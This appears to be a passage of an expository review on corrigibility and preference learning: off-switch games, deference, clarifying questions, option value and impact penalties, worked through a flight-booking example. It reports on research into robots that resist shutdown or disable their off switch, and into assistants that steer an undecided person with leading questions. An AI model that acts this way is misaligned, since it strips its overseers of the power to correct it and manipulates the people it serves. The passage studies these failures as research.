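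Deferring also fails if nothing the person does can change the learner's conclusion. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. She puts hers at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building the shape she wants would expect this move every time for her shape and half the time for the other, so the evidence favours her shape by only two to one. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of the other shape, it still considers that shape more likely, and no move available to her can stop it from building the wrong one.

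Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she puts a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first shape, because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the second. This gives her control whatever the robot believed beforehand. But the method also assumes that she has one goal. If her preferences conflicted, the robot would treat each move as a clear instruction and follow whichever preference she had acted on last.

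### When the learner has nothing left to learn

Critics of the off-switch argument point out that a robot could refuse to be switched off, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions. The game leaves out this option, and a robot that expects to take it later has a reason to resist the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding for itself.

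*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate about this between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its starting probabilities had ruled out the right one. While still uncertain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on something far from what they value. According to the article, the central disagreement is whether the robot's model of people can end up wrong in a way that no evidence will correct.

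It is easy to imagine this happening with a divided person. If Alice has no settled price for her time but the learner assumes she does, no single price will fit all her answers. Eventually the learner may expect to learn nothing from her next answer and act on the average, booking B on every trip like this one. If its model allowed for her making up her mind later, it would still have something to learn, and therefore a reason to defer.

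### When the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants and acts on that. The second robot does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when it infers that the order is best.

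The advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose Alice asks for flight E because it is the only one without an overnight layover, but the assistant knows only about prices and durations. Flight B is better on both, so an assistant that infers her preferences will never book E, however often she asks. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient and did much less harm.

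In one proposed test, the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its model would have led it to obey if that order were the only one it had seen. If the model would not often have led it to obey, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. A trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the test doesn't go far enough. Suppose a robot's software can't tell a good action from a bad one, and the robot always performs the bad one. The robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then do harm indefinitely.

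Carey also constructs a game in which the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it count a loss of 50 as a large gain. The loss occurs in half of those cases, so the person loses 2.5 on average from the error. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects a net loss whatever she orders. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that continuing is better. Forcing the robot to obey the command raises the expected result to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues think ignoring a shutdown command can be a feature, while Carey thinks it is a bug.

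Deference can also fail when the assistant and the person believe different things about the world. If the assistant thinks a cheap airline is about to cancel its flights and Alice doesn't, it may regard her choice as a mistake even if it knows exactly what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences undermine their guarantees and leave the problem to future work.

One response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five usual criteria for a system that accepts correction. It instead ranks several values in strict order of priority. Benavoli and colleagues similarly rank obeying a shutdown command above every other task. A rule like this would protect Alice's veto even when the veto carried no information. But a rule that always gave priority to the latest command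 would also cancel the instruction of the dieter who asked her assistant to refuse later requests for fast food.

### A person who wanted help

Alice may have turned to the assistant because she couldn't decide. If it hands the decision back, she still has to decide and has lost time. Benavoli and colleagues show that when messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to someone who makes no errors. An uncertain robot defers only when it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty. For the fast ticket, asking Alice is worth up to 24 points when the odds are 60 to 40, but only 0.6 when the assistant is 99% sure.

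But the robot in the off-switch game has to propose an action as well as defer to the person. An assistant that tells Alice it will book B unless she objects has picked an option and left her a veto. She can also tell it to choose for her, which is itself a decision.

This kind of help gives the assistant considerable influence over someone whose preferences conflict. If Alice would accept either B or C, she will probably get whichever the assistant proposes. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a robot that proposes what it expects to benefit the person most from one that proposes what she is most likely to accept. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it produces many messages and companies often charge for use. That strategy would also let an assistant get approval by appealing to whichever side of Alice was easier to please.

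Deferring to Alice doesn't prevent lock-in if the learner assumes that her priorities never change. Each consistent choice makes it more confident, and eventually it may stop consulting her. *The Specification Trap* objects that a model with uncertainty built in is still a fixed model of what a person might want. Designers can make the model less rigid by allowing for changes in priorities. If the learner assumes a 5% chance that Alice's priority switches between trips, it can never begin a trip more than 95% sure of her current priority. At 95%, buying the fast ticket outright is worth 35, while deferring to Alice is worth 38 if she makes no errors, so the learner still has a reason to ask her, however many fast tickets she has bought.

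## Asking the person

A learner that defers to Alice picks a flight and lets her refuse it. It could instead ask her a question before picking. Answering takes time, so the learner needs a way to judge whether the answer would be worth her time. Decision theorists had developed a method for this by the 1960s.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a learner expects its decision to be if it hears an answer before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents that receive vague requests. Let b(R) be the probability that the learner gives to reward function R. If it acts at once, the best expected score it can get is:

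V(b) = max over x of Σ b(R) × R(x)

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the probabilities from b to b_y. The value of the question is the best expected score after each answer, averaged over the answers, minus the best expected score now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

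Suppose the time and thrift rewards are equally likely to be Alice's true preference. If the assistant books without asking, it picks flight B, with an expected score of −35. If it asks whether time or money matters more and she answers truthfully, it books D or A accordingly and scores −18 either way. Her answer therefore raises the expected score by 17 points, and the assistant should ask if asking lowers the score by less than that. Taking a minute of her time lowers it by at most 0.15 points, since an hour is worth nine points under the time reward and one under the thrift reward. Interrupting her in a meeting would lower it more, but probably by less than 17 points.

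The answer is worth less if the assistant can already predict it fairly well. If it is 90% sure that she cares more about money, a truthful answer is worth 6.4, and at 99% it is worth 0.64. Unreliable answers are also worth less. At even odds, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth 10.6, and one with a 20% chance is worth 5.9.

The scale problem affects these figures too. If someone multiplies the thrift reward by ten, the same truthful answer is worth 32 instead of 17. The designer also has to measure the burden of an interruption on the same scale.

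### How a learner picks its questions

In active preference learning, the learner chooses its own questions so that it needs fewer of them. One standard method is Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It favours questions on which the remaining reward functions predict different answers:

score(q) = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer, given R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. A choice between flights A and D scores nearly one bit, because the time reward predicts D and the thrift reward predicts A. A choice between B and flight E, which is slower and more expensive, scores about zero because both rewards predict B. A question that Alice would answer at random whatever her reward function also scores about zero, because knowing what she wanted would not help the learner predict her answer.

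If the learner also considers the prices in between, it can narrow them down by binary search. Flight C costs $4 more than B and saves three hours, so her choice between them shows whether she values an hour at more than $1.33. If she picks C, the assistant asks about C and D, and if she picks B, it asks about A and B. Two truthful answers are enough to choose among the four flights.

But BALD rewards anything the learner finds out about a person, useful or not. Suppose the learner also tracks whether Alice wants a vegetarian meal, and all four flights serve one. A question about her meal could score a full bit, but its value of information is zero because the answer wouldn't affect which flight to book.

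*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that simulates a person's possible answers and estimates how much each would improve its next action. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that only tried to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with one of the models tested. In simulated cooking tasks, where a person might have an unstated preference for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

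REVOIR also allows for the person correcting it afterwards. When simulated users could reject a wrong answer and explain what they meant, it asked fewer questions, because acting first was often as informative as asking. Acting first suits a ticket that Alice can cancel for free much better than a non-refundable one. General-purpose reasoning models weren't good at choosing between asking and acting. With more reasoning effort, they mostly asked fewer questions, whether or not a question would have helped.

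In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, an agent saw five of a user's past flight choices, could ask questions, and then had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all their tasks, using value of information to decide when to ask matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same penalty per question, the agent questioned people for longer when diagnosing a disease than when guessing an animal, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much. It still asked too much when the penalty was very high. In one such test it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero.

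Both methods look only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be worth asking because it makes later questions useful. For example, learning that Alice is travelling for work might not change the choice of flight, but it would give the assistant a reason to ask when her first meeting starts. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a method that searches several questions ahead, and stresses that the choice and order of questions strongly affect the outcome. A better order mainly gets the learner to the right answer sooner when the person's preferences are settled, but the order may change the answer when they aren't.

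### Answers made up on the spot

The discussion so far has assumed that Alice already has a preference for the question to reveal. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research and concludes that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. Part of the evidence is that logically equivalent ways of asking lead to systematically different answers.

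*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises two classic examples of inconsistent preferences. People sometimes choose one option over another but give the other a higher numerical rating. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. The paper suggests that people who rate AI responses may similarly invent a preference when a comparison is ambiguous or involves their values. It also acknowledges that inconsistency can still be informative, since someone who picks the same option in 75% of contexts may just have a weak preference for it.

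The assistant could ask Alice whether she would pay $4 to save three hours, or whether she would travel three more hours to save $4. Both questions are about B and C. If she knows what her time is worth, she will say yes to one and no to the other. If she doesn't, she might say yes to whichever she hears, because each mentions a benefit and makes the sacrifice sound reasonable. A learner that takes her answer as reporting a fixed preference would then rule out half of the possible prices because of how it worded the question.

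Asking can make the booking worse when the person is torn. Suppose Alice says whatever comes to mind, and both rewards continue to count equally. The assistant expects her answer to be worth 17 points. It then books A or D, each of which averages −50 under the two rewards, 15 points less than if it had booked B without asking.

The calculation is different if Alice makes up her mind by answering. People sometimes settle a question by having to say something out loud, and her answer then deserves respect as a decision, even though it isn't evidence of what she wanted beforehand. But this gives the assistant an incentive to influence the decision. Suppose D has sold out. The best remaining flight scores −24 if she decides time matters more and −18 if she decides money does. A neutral question that she is equally likely to answer either way yields −21 on average, while a leading question that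 always gets her to choose money yields −18. If the assistant correctly predicts that she will form her preference as she answers, and judges the result by that preference, it will choose the leading question.

### Letting people say they can't decide

An assistant could get fewer invented answers by letting people decline to choose. Some evidence suggests that people would use this option. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had each compared three pairs of kidney patients, and found signs of indecision in 18, such as arguing back and forth or discomfort with choosing. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had no dependents.

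Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person wanted a rule for selecting one of five candidates, and cared about five features of the candidates to different degrees. Flanigan and Si drew 40 sets of weights for these features at random. They counted a person as undecided when some of her priorities favored one option about as strongly as others favored the alternative, or when her priorities hardly favored either. They tried three ways she might answer anyway. The learner used BALD to choose questions, assumed every answer came from a standard noisy-choice model, and stopped when its estimate settled.

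| How the undecided person answers | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that favours either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Regret here is a share of the gap in value between the best and worst candidates. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. This hardly mattered on a typical decision, because the weights still pointed in roughly the right direction, but the worst decisions could be very bad. Some errors were systematic. When undecided people fell back on their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. For example, if Alice settles hard choices by looking at the price, a learner will overestimate how much she cares about money.

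The learner did much better when people could say they couldn't decide. With a moderate amount of indecision, its error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014. A learner that only accepted a choice still had an error of 0.16, even though the people in that test answered exactly according to its model. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worse still, at 0.34. Letting people specify whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference to how fast the learner improved.

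Indecision helps because it shows that two options are nearly balanced. If Alice can't choose between B and C, an hour is probably worth about $1.33 to her. A choice would only have shown whether it was worth more or less than that. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might say they can't decide to avoid the effort of choosing, and that the advantage may be smaller when the learner doesn't choose its own questions.

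A more basic limitation is that every simulated person had exact weights, even the undecided ones, so their preferences were determinate even when the learner didn't know them. If Alice has no price for her time, a learner that interprets "I can't decide" as "about $1.33 an hour" has invented one for her. The learner could distinguish the two cases by changing the fare slightly, as in the small-improvement argument, but it would have to ask Alice to choose again just after she said she couldn't decide.

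### Asking again

The best evidence on repeated questions comes from a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues, in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions on a written form. The first study had 165 students. The second recruited 277 people across the United States, of whom 224 finished. In the second study, people who had used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them. The differences were small, at 0.05 to 0.07 on standardised measures of commitment and 0.04 on doubt. They were also slightly more flexible about their careers, which may be good for someone who is undecided.

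Nepal, Soh and colleagues analysed all 17,930 conversational turns from both studies to find out what had happened (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, forthcoming 2027). The form and the agent both asked people to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a plan. The form accepted whatever they wrote, but the agent nearly always asked again if they hesitated. In the second study, people hesitated in about 15% of their 1,145 answers to a demand to decide. Just over half of the repeated demands led to a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others. They scored 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, about half a point below the rest.

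On average, people received about ten demands to decide, and those who received more ended the second study with more doubt. Among 107 people, each standard deviation of extra demands was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more doubt (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender. Of the 32 relationships tested between the agent's or the person's behaviour and the final outcomes, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

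The demands may not have caused the doubt. The agent pressed people who hesitated, and those people might have grown more doubtful anyway. The relationship was also weaker for repeated demands alone, at 0.12, and not statistically significant, which counts somewhat against the idea that asking again increases doubt. In the first study the figure for all demands was 0.10, also not significant, and in the second it fell to 0.13 when the day with the most demands was excluded. Nothing in the conversations predicted how people felt a month later. Nepal and colleagues therefore treat pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation, not a proven cause.

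Still, their advice takes little effort to follow. They recommend asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. They also advise against praising an option in the same message that asks someone to choose, as the agent did in 45% of its demands.

Another trial is more favorable to AI coaching. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 working adults to set career goals with an AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with a written exercise, or with no help. Two weeks later, among the 323 people in the analysis, those who had used the coach reported a third of a standard deviation more progress than those who had no help. Their advantage over the written exercise was 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. They felt more accountable for their goals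 than the people who had done the written exercise, but they were no more committed to them and no more likely to be pursuing them for their own reasons.

These results are compatible with those of Soh and colleagues, because making progress on a goal is different from feeling settled about a career. Neither trial shows that a conversation helps people settle on what they want better than a form does. Feeling accountable helps only if the goal was a good one. Someone who named a goal because the coach was waiting for an answer might work at it for longer than she should. However, in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, Wen and Ma (2026) found that a guided exercise improved 111 Chinese university students' sense of agency and authenticity and made their values clearer. The effect of asking probably depends a good deal on whether the AI is helping someone think or trying to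 get an answer out of her.

### When to stop asking

Researchers often evaluate assistants with simulated users who know everything they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that this encourages agents to ask too many questions, because such users can answer all of them. In its tests, models such as OpenAI's gpt-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. The paper instead models a user who begins with preferences about only some features of a product and forms others during the conversation. The agent learns little by asking about a feature she hasn't considered, so it may need to explain the feature or show her some options first. Alice might not know how much she minds a late arrival until she sees a flight that lands at midnight.

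Alice may remain undecided even after she has seen the options. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should work out why it can't predict what someone wants. If it has seen too little of the person, it should ask or keep watching. If its predictions remain ambiguous despite plenty of observation, it should consider that the person may have no stable preference and stop trying to find one. It could then rotate among acceptable options, choose the one that is easiest to reverse, or ask only when a lot is at stake.

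An and colleagues present this as a vision for future home assistants and haven't tested it. They cite a machine learning method that rewards a system for improving its predictions, so that it doesn't waste effort on things that are random. An assistant could apply the same idea by checking whether Alice's last few answers have made it better at predicting the next one. If she has chosen speed five times and savings five times, in no apparent pattern, an eleventh answer is unlikely to help.

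The assistant's next step depends on why the person is inconsistent. Rotating between options is fine for someone who likes several kinds of music, but not for the dieter, who never meant to alternate between salads and burgers. A reversible option is safer because it doesn't assume that she wants the alternation to continue. It also makes sense to save questions for important decisions, but people often find these hardest, so the assistant has to accept "not yet" as a reply.

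The assistant should also be willing to start asking again about future flights, even if Alice was undecided about this one. Her indecision might end when she changes jobs, or it might apply only to certain trips. *PrefDisco* (2025) defines preferences separately for each task, because the same person can want different things from an answer to the same medical question in different situations.

### Which questions respect autonomy and avoid lock-in

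Questions about Alice's circumstances are the safest. She can truthfully say whether she has to be anywhere the evening she lands, even if she has no idea what an hour is worth to her. Her answer may also remove the conflict. If a friend is meeting her for dinner, only the faster flights will do, and if nobody is expecting her, she may decide the slow one is fine. The answer will make her decision easier, but the assistant shouldn't use it to decide for her.

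Asking her about preferences she has already settled also respects her autonomy, as long as she can refuse to answer. Dong and colleagues say users must always be able to refuse. To avoid lock-in, the assistant should store her answer with its date and the trip it was about, because "time matters more" is good evidence about the flight she was discussing but weaker evidence about a holiday two years later.

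A forced choice between two options fails both tests when Alice is undecided. It makes her state a preference she doesn't have, and the learner then applies it to later trips. Letting her say she can't decide fixes the first problem, but it fixes the second only if the learner records that she was undecided and doesn't turn her reply into an estimate of what her time is worth. It is reasonable to ask her again because the fare has changed or she has a new job, but asking again because she hesitated fails on autonomy, since it treats her reply as if it didn't count.

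The assistant can also ask her to make a decision instead of reporting a preference. It could tell her that C costs $4 more than B and arrives three hours sooner, and ask whether to book one of them or leave it for now. This wording presents the cost and the benefit together and doesn't recommend either flight. Her answer is a decision about this ticket, whether or not she had a preference beforehand. If she picks a flight, the assistant should book it but conclude very little about the next one, to avoid lock-in. Leaving it for now is also a valid answer, but she won't have a ticket, and the fares may go up while she thinks.

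## Keeping options open while the person makes up their mind

If Alice would rather not choose a flight yet, the assistant can try to keep the flights available until she does. Some airlines hold a fare for a fee, and a refundable ticket has much the same effect. The assistant then outputs a plan that preserves option value, the value of being able to choose later, when she knows more or is more settled on what she wants.

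### The economics of choosing later

Economists study this by asking how people choose between menus when they will pick something from the menu later. If a diner already knows that she will want fish, a menu of fish and steak is worth no more to her than fish alone. But people often prefer a menu with both to either dish by itself. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, shows that such a person can be choosing quite sensibly, as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her value for a menu takes this form:

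V(menu) = Σ over s of max over x in the menu of u(x, s)

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and u(x, s) is the worth of item x to her if she has that taste, multiplied by the probability that she has it. If Alice is equally likely to end up with the time reward or the thrift reward, the menu of all four flights is worth −18 to her. A menu with only flight B is worth −35, and one with only flight A is worth −50.

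Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, studied irreversible choices in 1974. Their standard example is a forest that a government can clear now or preserve for the time being. Clearing it now settles the matter for good, while preserving it leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of keeping the choice open as:

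E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

The first term is what the government can expect if it learns the forest's value before deciding. The second is what it can expect if it decides now, using averages. The difference is never negative, and it has the same form as the value of asking a question.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. If it does, waiting and then preserving the forest is worth 320, and waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If it doesn't, preserving is worth 60 and clearing is still worth 140. At even odds, waiting and then choosing the better option is worth 230, compared with 190 for committing now to preserve the forest forever.

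There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to wait a year and learn more accounted for over 75% of what people would pay for the option to improve the water. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

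Fisher stresses that postponing a decision is worth something only if the decision maker learns by waiting. The forest's value is a fact that biologists can discover, but Alice's preference may not exist yet, so waiting helps her only if she forms one.

### Holding all four flights

Suppose the assistant can hold seats on every flight for a fee that costs f points. Alice will settle on time or thrift with probability q, each being equally likely, and will otherwise take B. If she settles, she gets her best flight, at −18. If she doesn't, she gets B at −35, which is what the assistant would have booked anyway. Holding the seats therefore gains:

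q × (−18) + (1 − q) × (−35) − f − (−35) = 17q − f

If Alice never makes up her mind, q is zero and she has paid the fee for nothing. Spending a dollar loses one point under the time reward and nine under the thrift reward, or five on average. A $1 hold is therefore worth buying if she has more than a 29% chance of making up her mind before it expires. A hold costing more than $3.40 is never worth buying.

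A truthful answer from Alice was also worth 17 points when the assistant could ask about her priorities. If she already has a preference that the assistant doesn't know, it should ask her and save the fee. Holding seats makes sense when she has no preference yet but may soon form one. The assistant may need to hold only one seat. If D is about to sell out and the other three flights will be available all week, holding D keeps every option open.

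Once the assistant has paid the fee, it gains 17 points if Alice settles, no matter what leads her to do so. This gives it a reason to press her for a decision, which could make her settle on a preference she doesn't really have. The assistant should estimate q without trying to increase it.

### Penalising lost abilities

An assistant that does more than book flights can't list every option it might destroy. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a general method called attainable utility preservation. Its example is a factory robot with a badly written reward, which might break expensive equipment before its designers can correct the mistake. Under this method, the robot should avoid actions that greatly change what it could achieve under other rewards.

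The method uses Q-values. Q_R(s, a) is the most reward an agent can expect under R if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The designers supply some extra reward functions R_i, and the penalty for an action is its total effect on them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_Ri(s, a) − Q_Ri(s, ∅)|

The robot maximises its main reward minus λ times a rescaled version of this penalty, where λ is a weight. The extra rewards can be random. In one small simulated world, five random reward functions were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck forever. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that abilities tend to go together, since a broken machine hinders many different goals.

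The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more under almost any reward. In the simulations, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues nevertheless count only losses, because they want an agent to keep its ability to pursue whatever reward turns out to be right and don't mind if that ability grows. They average the loss over the rewards the person might have:

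Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a). It can start a plan that would have a large impact, then pause before the step that would destroy an option and find out more about what the person wants, whereas Turner's agent avoids such plans altogether.

If Alice can put off booking without losing any of the flights, a non-refundable ticket has these impacts at even odds:

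| Ticket | Loss under time reward | Loss under thrift reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 0 | 32 |
| B | 29 | 5 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 22 |
| D | 0 | 64 | 32 |

An assistant that plans with the average reward would book B if it had to book something, but it will put off the booking as long as waiting loses fewer than 17λ points. The weight λ therefore plays the same role as q in the earlier calculation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues usually set λ to 1, which in Alice's case amounts to assuming that she is certain to make up her mind. If she never does, the assistant will keep waiting and lose up to 17 points each time.

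### Two sources that contradict each other

The impact formula needs a distribution over the rewards Alice might have. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask what that distribution should be when two sources of evidence conflict. In their main example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. At least one of these must be misleading about what she prefers. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

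The usual way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods:

p(R | R₁, R₂) ∝ p(R) × p(R₁ | R) × p(R₂ | R)

When the sources conflict, no candidate explains both well, but the learner can still assign nearly all its probability to one of them, as it did after Alice's second cheap ticket.

Multiplying likelihoods can also make the learner too confident. Suppose Alice's words and purchases each indicate her weights with a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a distribution centred on −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight. The distribution would be just as narrow if the two sources had agreed. The weights that each source suggested are more than five standard deviations from the centre, so the learner has almost ruled out both sets.

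Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a distribution that stays broad when the sources conflict, and they set out four desiderata:

1. It should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about something different. For Alice, this adds a reward of −1 per dollar and −1 per hour, and another of −9 and −9. Both value an hour at $1.
2. It should include the trade-offs in between, such as the prices for Alice's time that make B or C the best flight.
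3. It should be informative. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the rewards in the distribution should too. A household robot doesn't need to ask whether to wash the dishes with soap if both of its sources already favour soap.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source favours is about equally probable.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of averaging the numbers in the rewards:

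1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of behaviour. Each run follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise, with some Boltzmann noise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward to the whole batch, as if a single person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new values of b. The fitted rewards make up the distribution.

This largely avoids the scale problem. Multiplying the thrift reward by ten hardly changes which flights a thrifty traveller buys, so it hardly changes the batch.

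MIRD also guarantees that, if Alice's true reward is linear, the agent's expected score is no lower than what she would get by following the worse of the two sources. If b is 0.7, about 70% of the simulated trips use flight D and 30% use A, with an average price of $6.60 and an average duration of 3.4 hours. An agent that follows the fitted reward, with the same noise, reproduces those averages, so its expected score is a weighted average of what Alice would get by following each source. The guarantee holds even if neither source is right. For example, if A and D both include a suitcase and B doesn't, an agent using MIRD keeps the suitcase, while one that averages the two rewards books B and loses it.

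Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as the best possible guarantee for an agent that follows a reward from such a distribution, but it is weak in Alice's case. Under the time reward, following the worse source means booking flight A, which scores −82, whereas booking flight B would score at least −47 under either reward.

The fitted rewards can also be strange. A noisy traveller who disliked both spending and travelling would often choose B or C, but the simulated batch contains almost none of either. With β at 1, the reward that best fits an even mixture of A and D gives Alice about 2.3 points for each dollar she spends and each hour she travels. This predicts the batch well, but if the airline added flight E, at $7 and six hours, an assistant following the fitted reward would book it. The guarantee applies only to the options in the simulation. For cases where it matters more that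 the distribution includes the true reward, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a variant, MIRD-IF, which also simulates rewards that take each weight from either source.

### Flour, dough and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent there can turn flour into dough or pasta, and can turn dough into cake or avocado toast. Every step is irreversible. One source gives cake a reward of 3, the other gives toast a reward of 3, and both give pasta a reward of 1. The agent used the impact formula with a distribution from one of seven methods, including these six:

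| How the learner combines the sources | Could she want pasta most? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two rewards | No | Makes cake or toast |
| Blends them in varying proportions | No | Makes dough |
| MIRD | No | Makes dough |
| Multiplies likelihoods, assuming normal errors | Yes | Keeps the flour |
| Takes each weight from either source | Yes | Keeps the flour |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Keeps the flour |

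Cake and toast are the favourites, but each gets a reward of zero from one of the sources. A learner that can take each weight from either source therefore allows for the possibility that the person cares for neither and wants pasta. Making dough would rule out pasta, so the agent leaves the flour alone.

Whether that is right depends on how wrong the sources might be. If one of them is right about what the person wants most, the agent should make dough, which gets it closer to both cake and toast. If both might be wrong, it should keep the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, since a distribution broad enough to protect the option of making pasta is too uninformative to justify making dough.

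For Alice, the equivalent of making dough might be renewing her passport, which she will need for any of the four flights. An assistant can usually take steps like this while she is still deciding. But if she might prefer not to travel at all, renewing the passport could waste her money, just as making dough wastes flour that someone wanted for pasta.

Too much caution can also stop an agent from doing what both sources support. In a second test, one source gave cake a reward of 1, and the other, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, gave it about 0.1. The agent baked another cake under every method except multiplying likelihoods with normal errors, which left a probability of about 22% that the person disliked cake. That method was too confident about Alice's flights and too cautious here because its spread depends on the error the designer assumes, not on how much the sources disagree.

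In a third test, the sources agreed that pasta was worthless but gave toast a much larger reward than cake. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at preserving the choice by making dough. However, they sometimes led the agent to do nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning had given dough a negative reward.

These were toy problems in which the agent knew exactly how the kitchen worked. MIRD has to run inverse reinforcement learning again for every reward it samples, which could take a lot of computation in a realistic setting. Later work has addressed parts of the problem. For example, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also preserves opposing rewards when comparisons conflict. Other researchers have tried to keep a person's options open without inferring any rewards.

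### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens. *AvE* (2020) proposes that assistants increase it directly, by clearing a path for people instead of guessing where they want to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it as the mutual information between what a person does now and the state she ends up in later:

I(action; future) = H(future) − H(future, given the action)

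H is entropy, as before. If Alice has four buttons that each book a different flight, and she presses them equally often, her empowerment is two bits. If all four buttons book A, it is zero.

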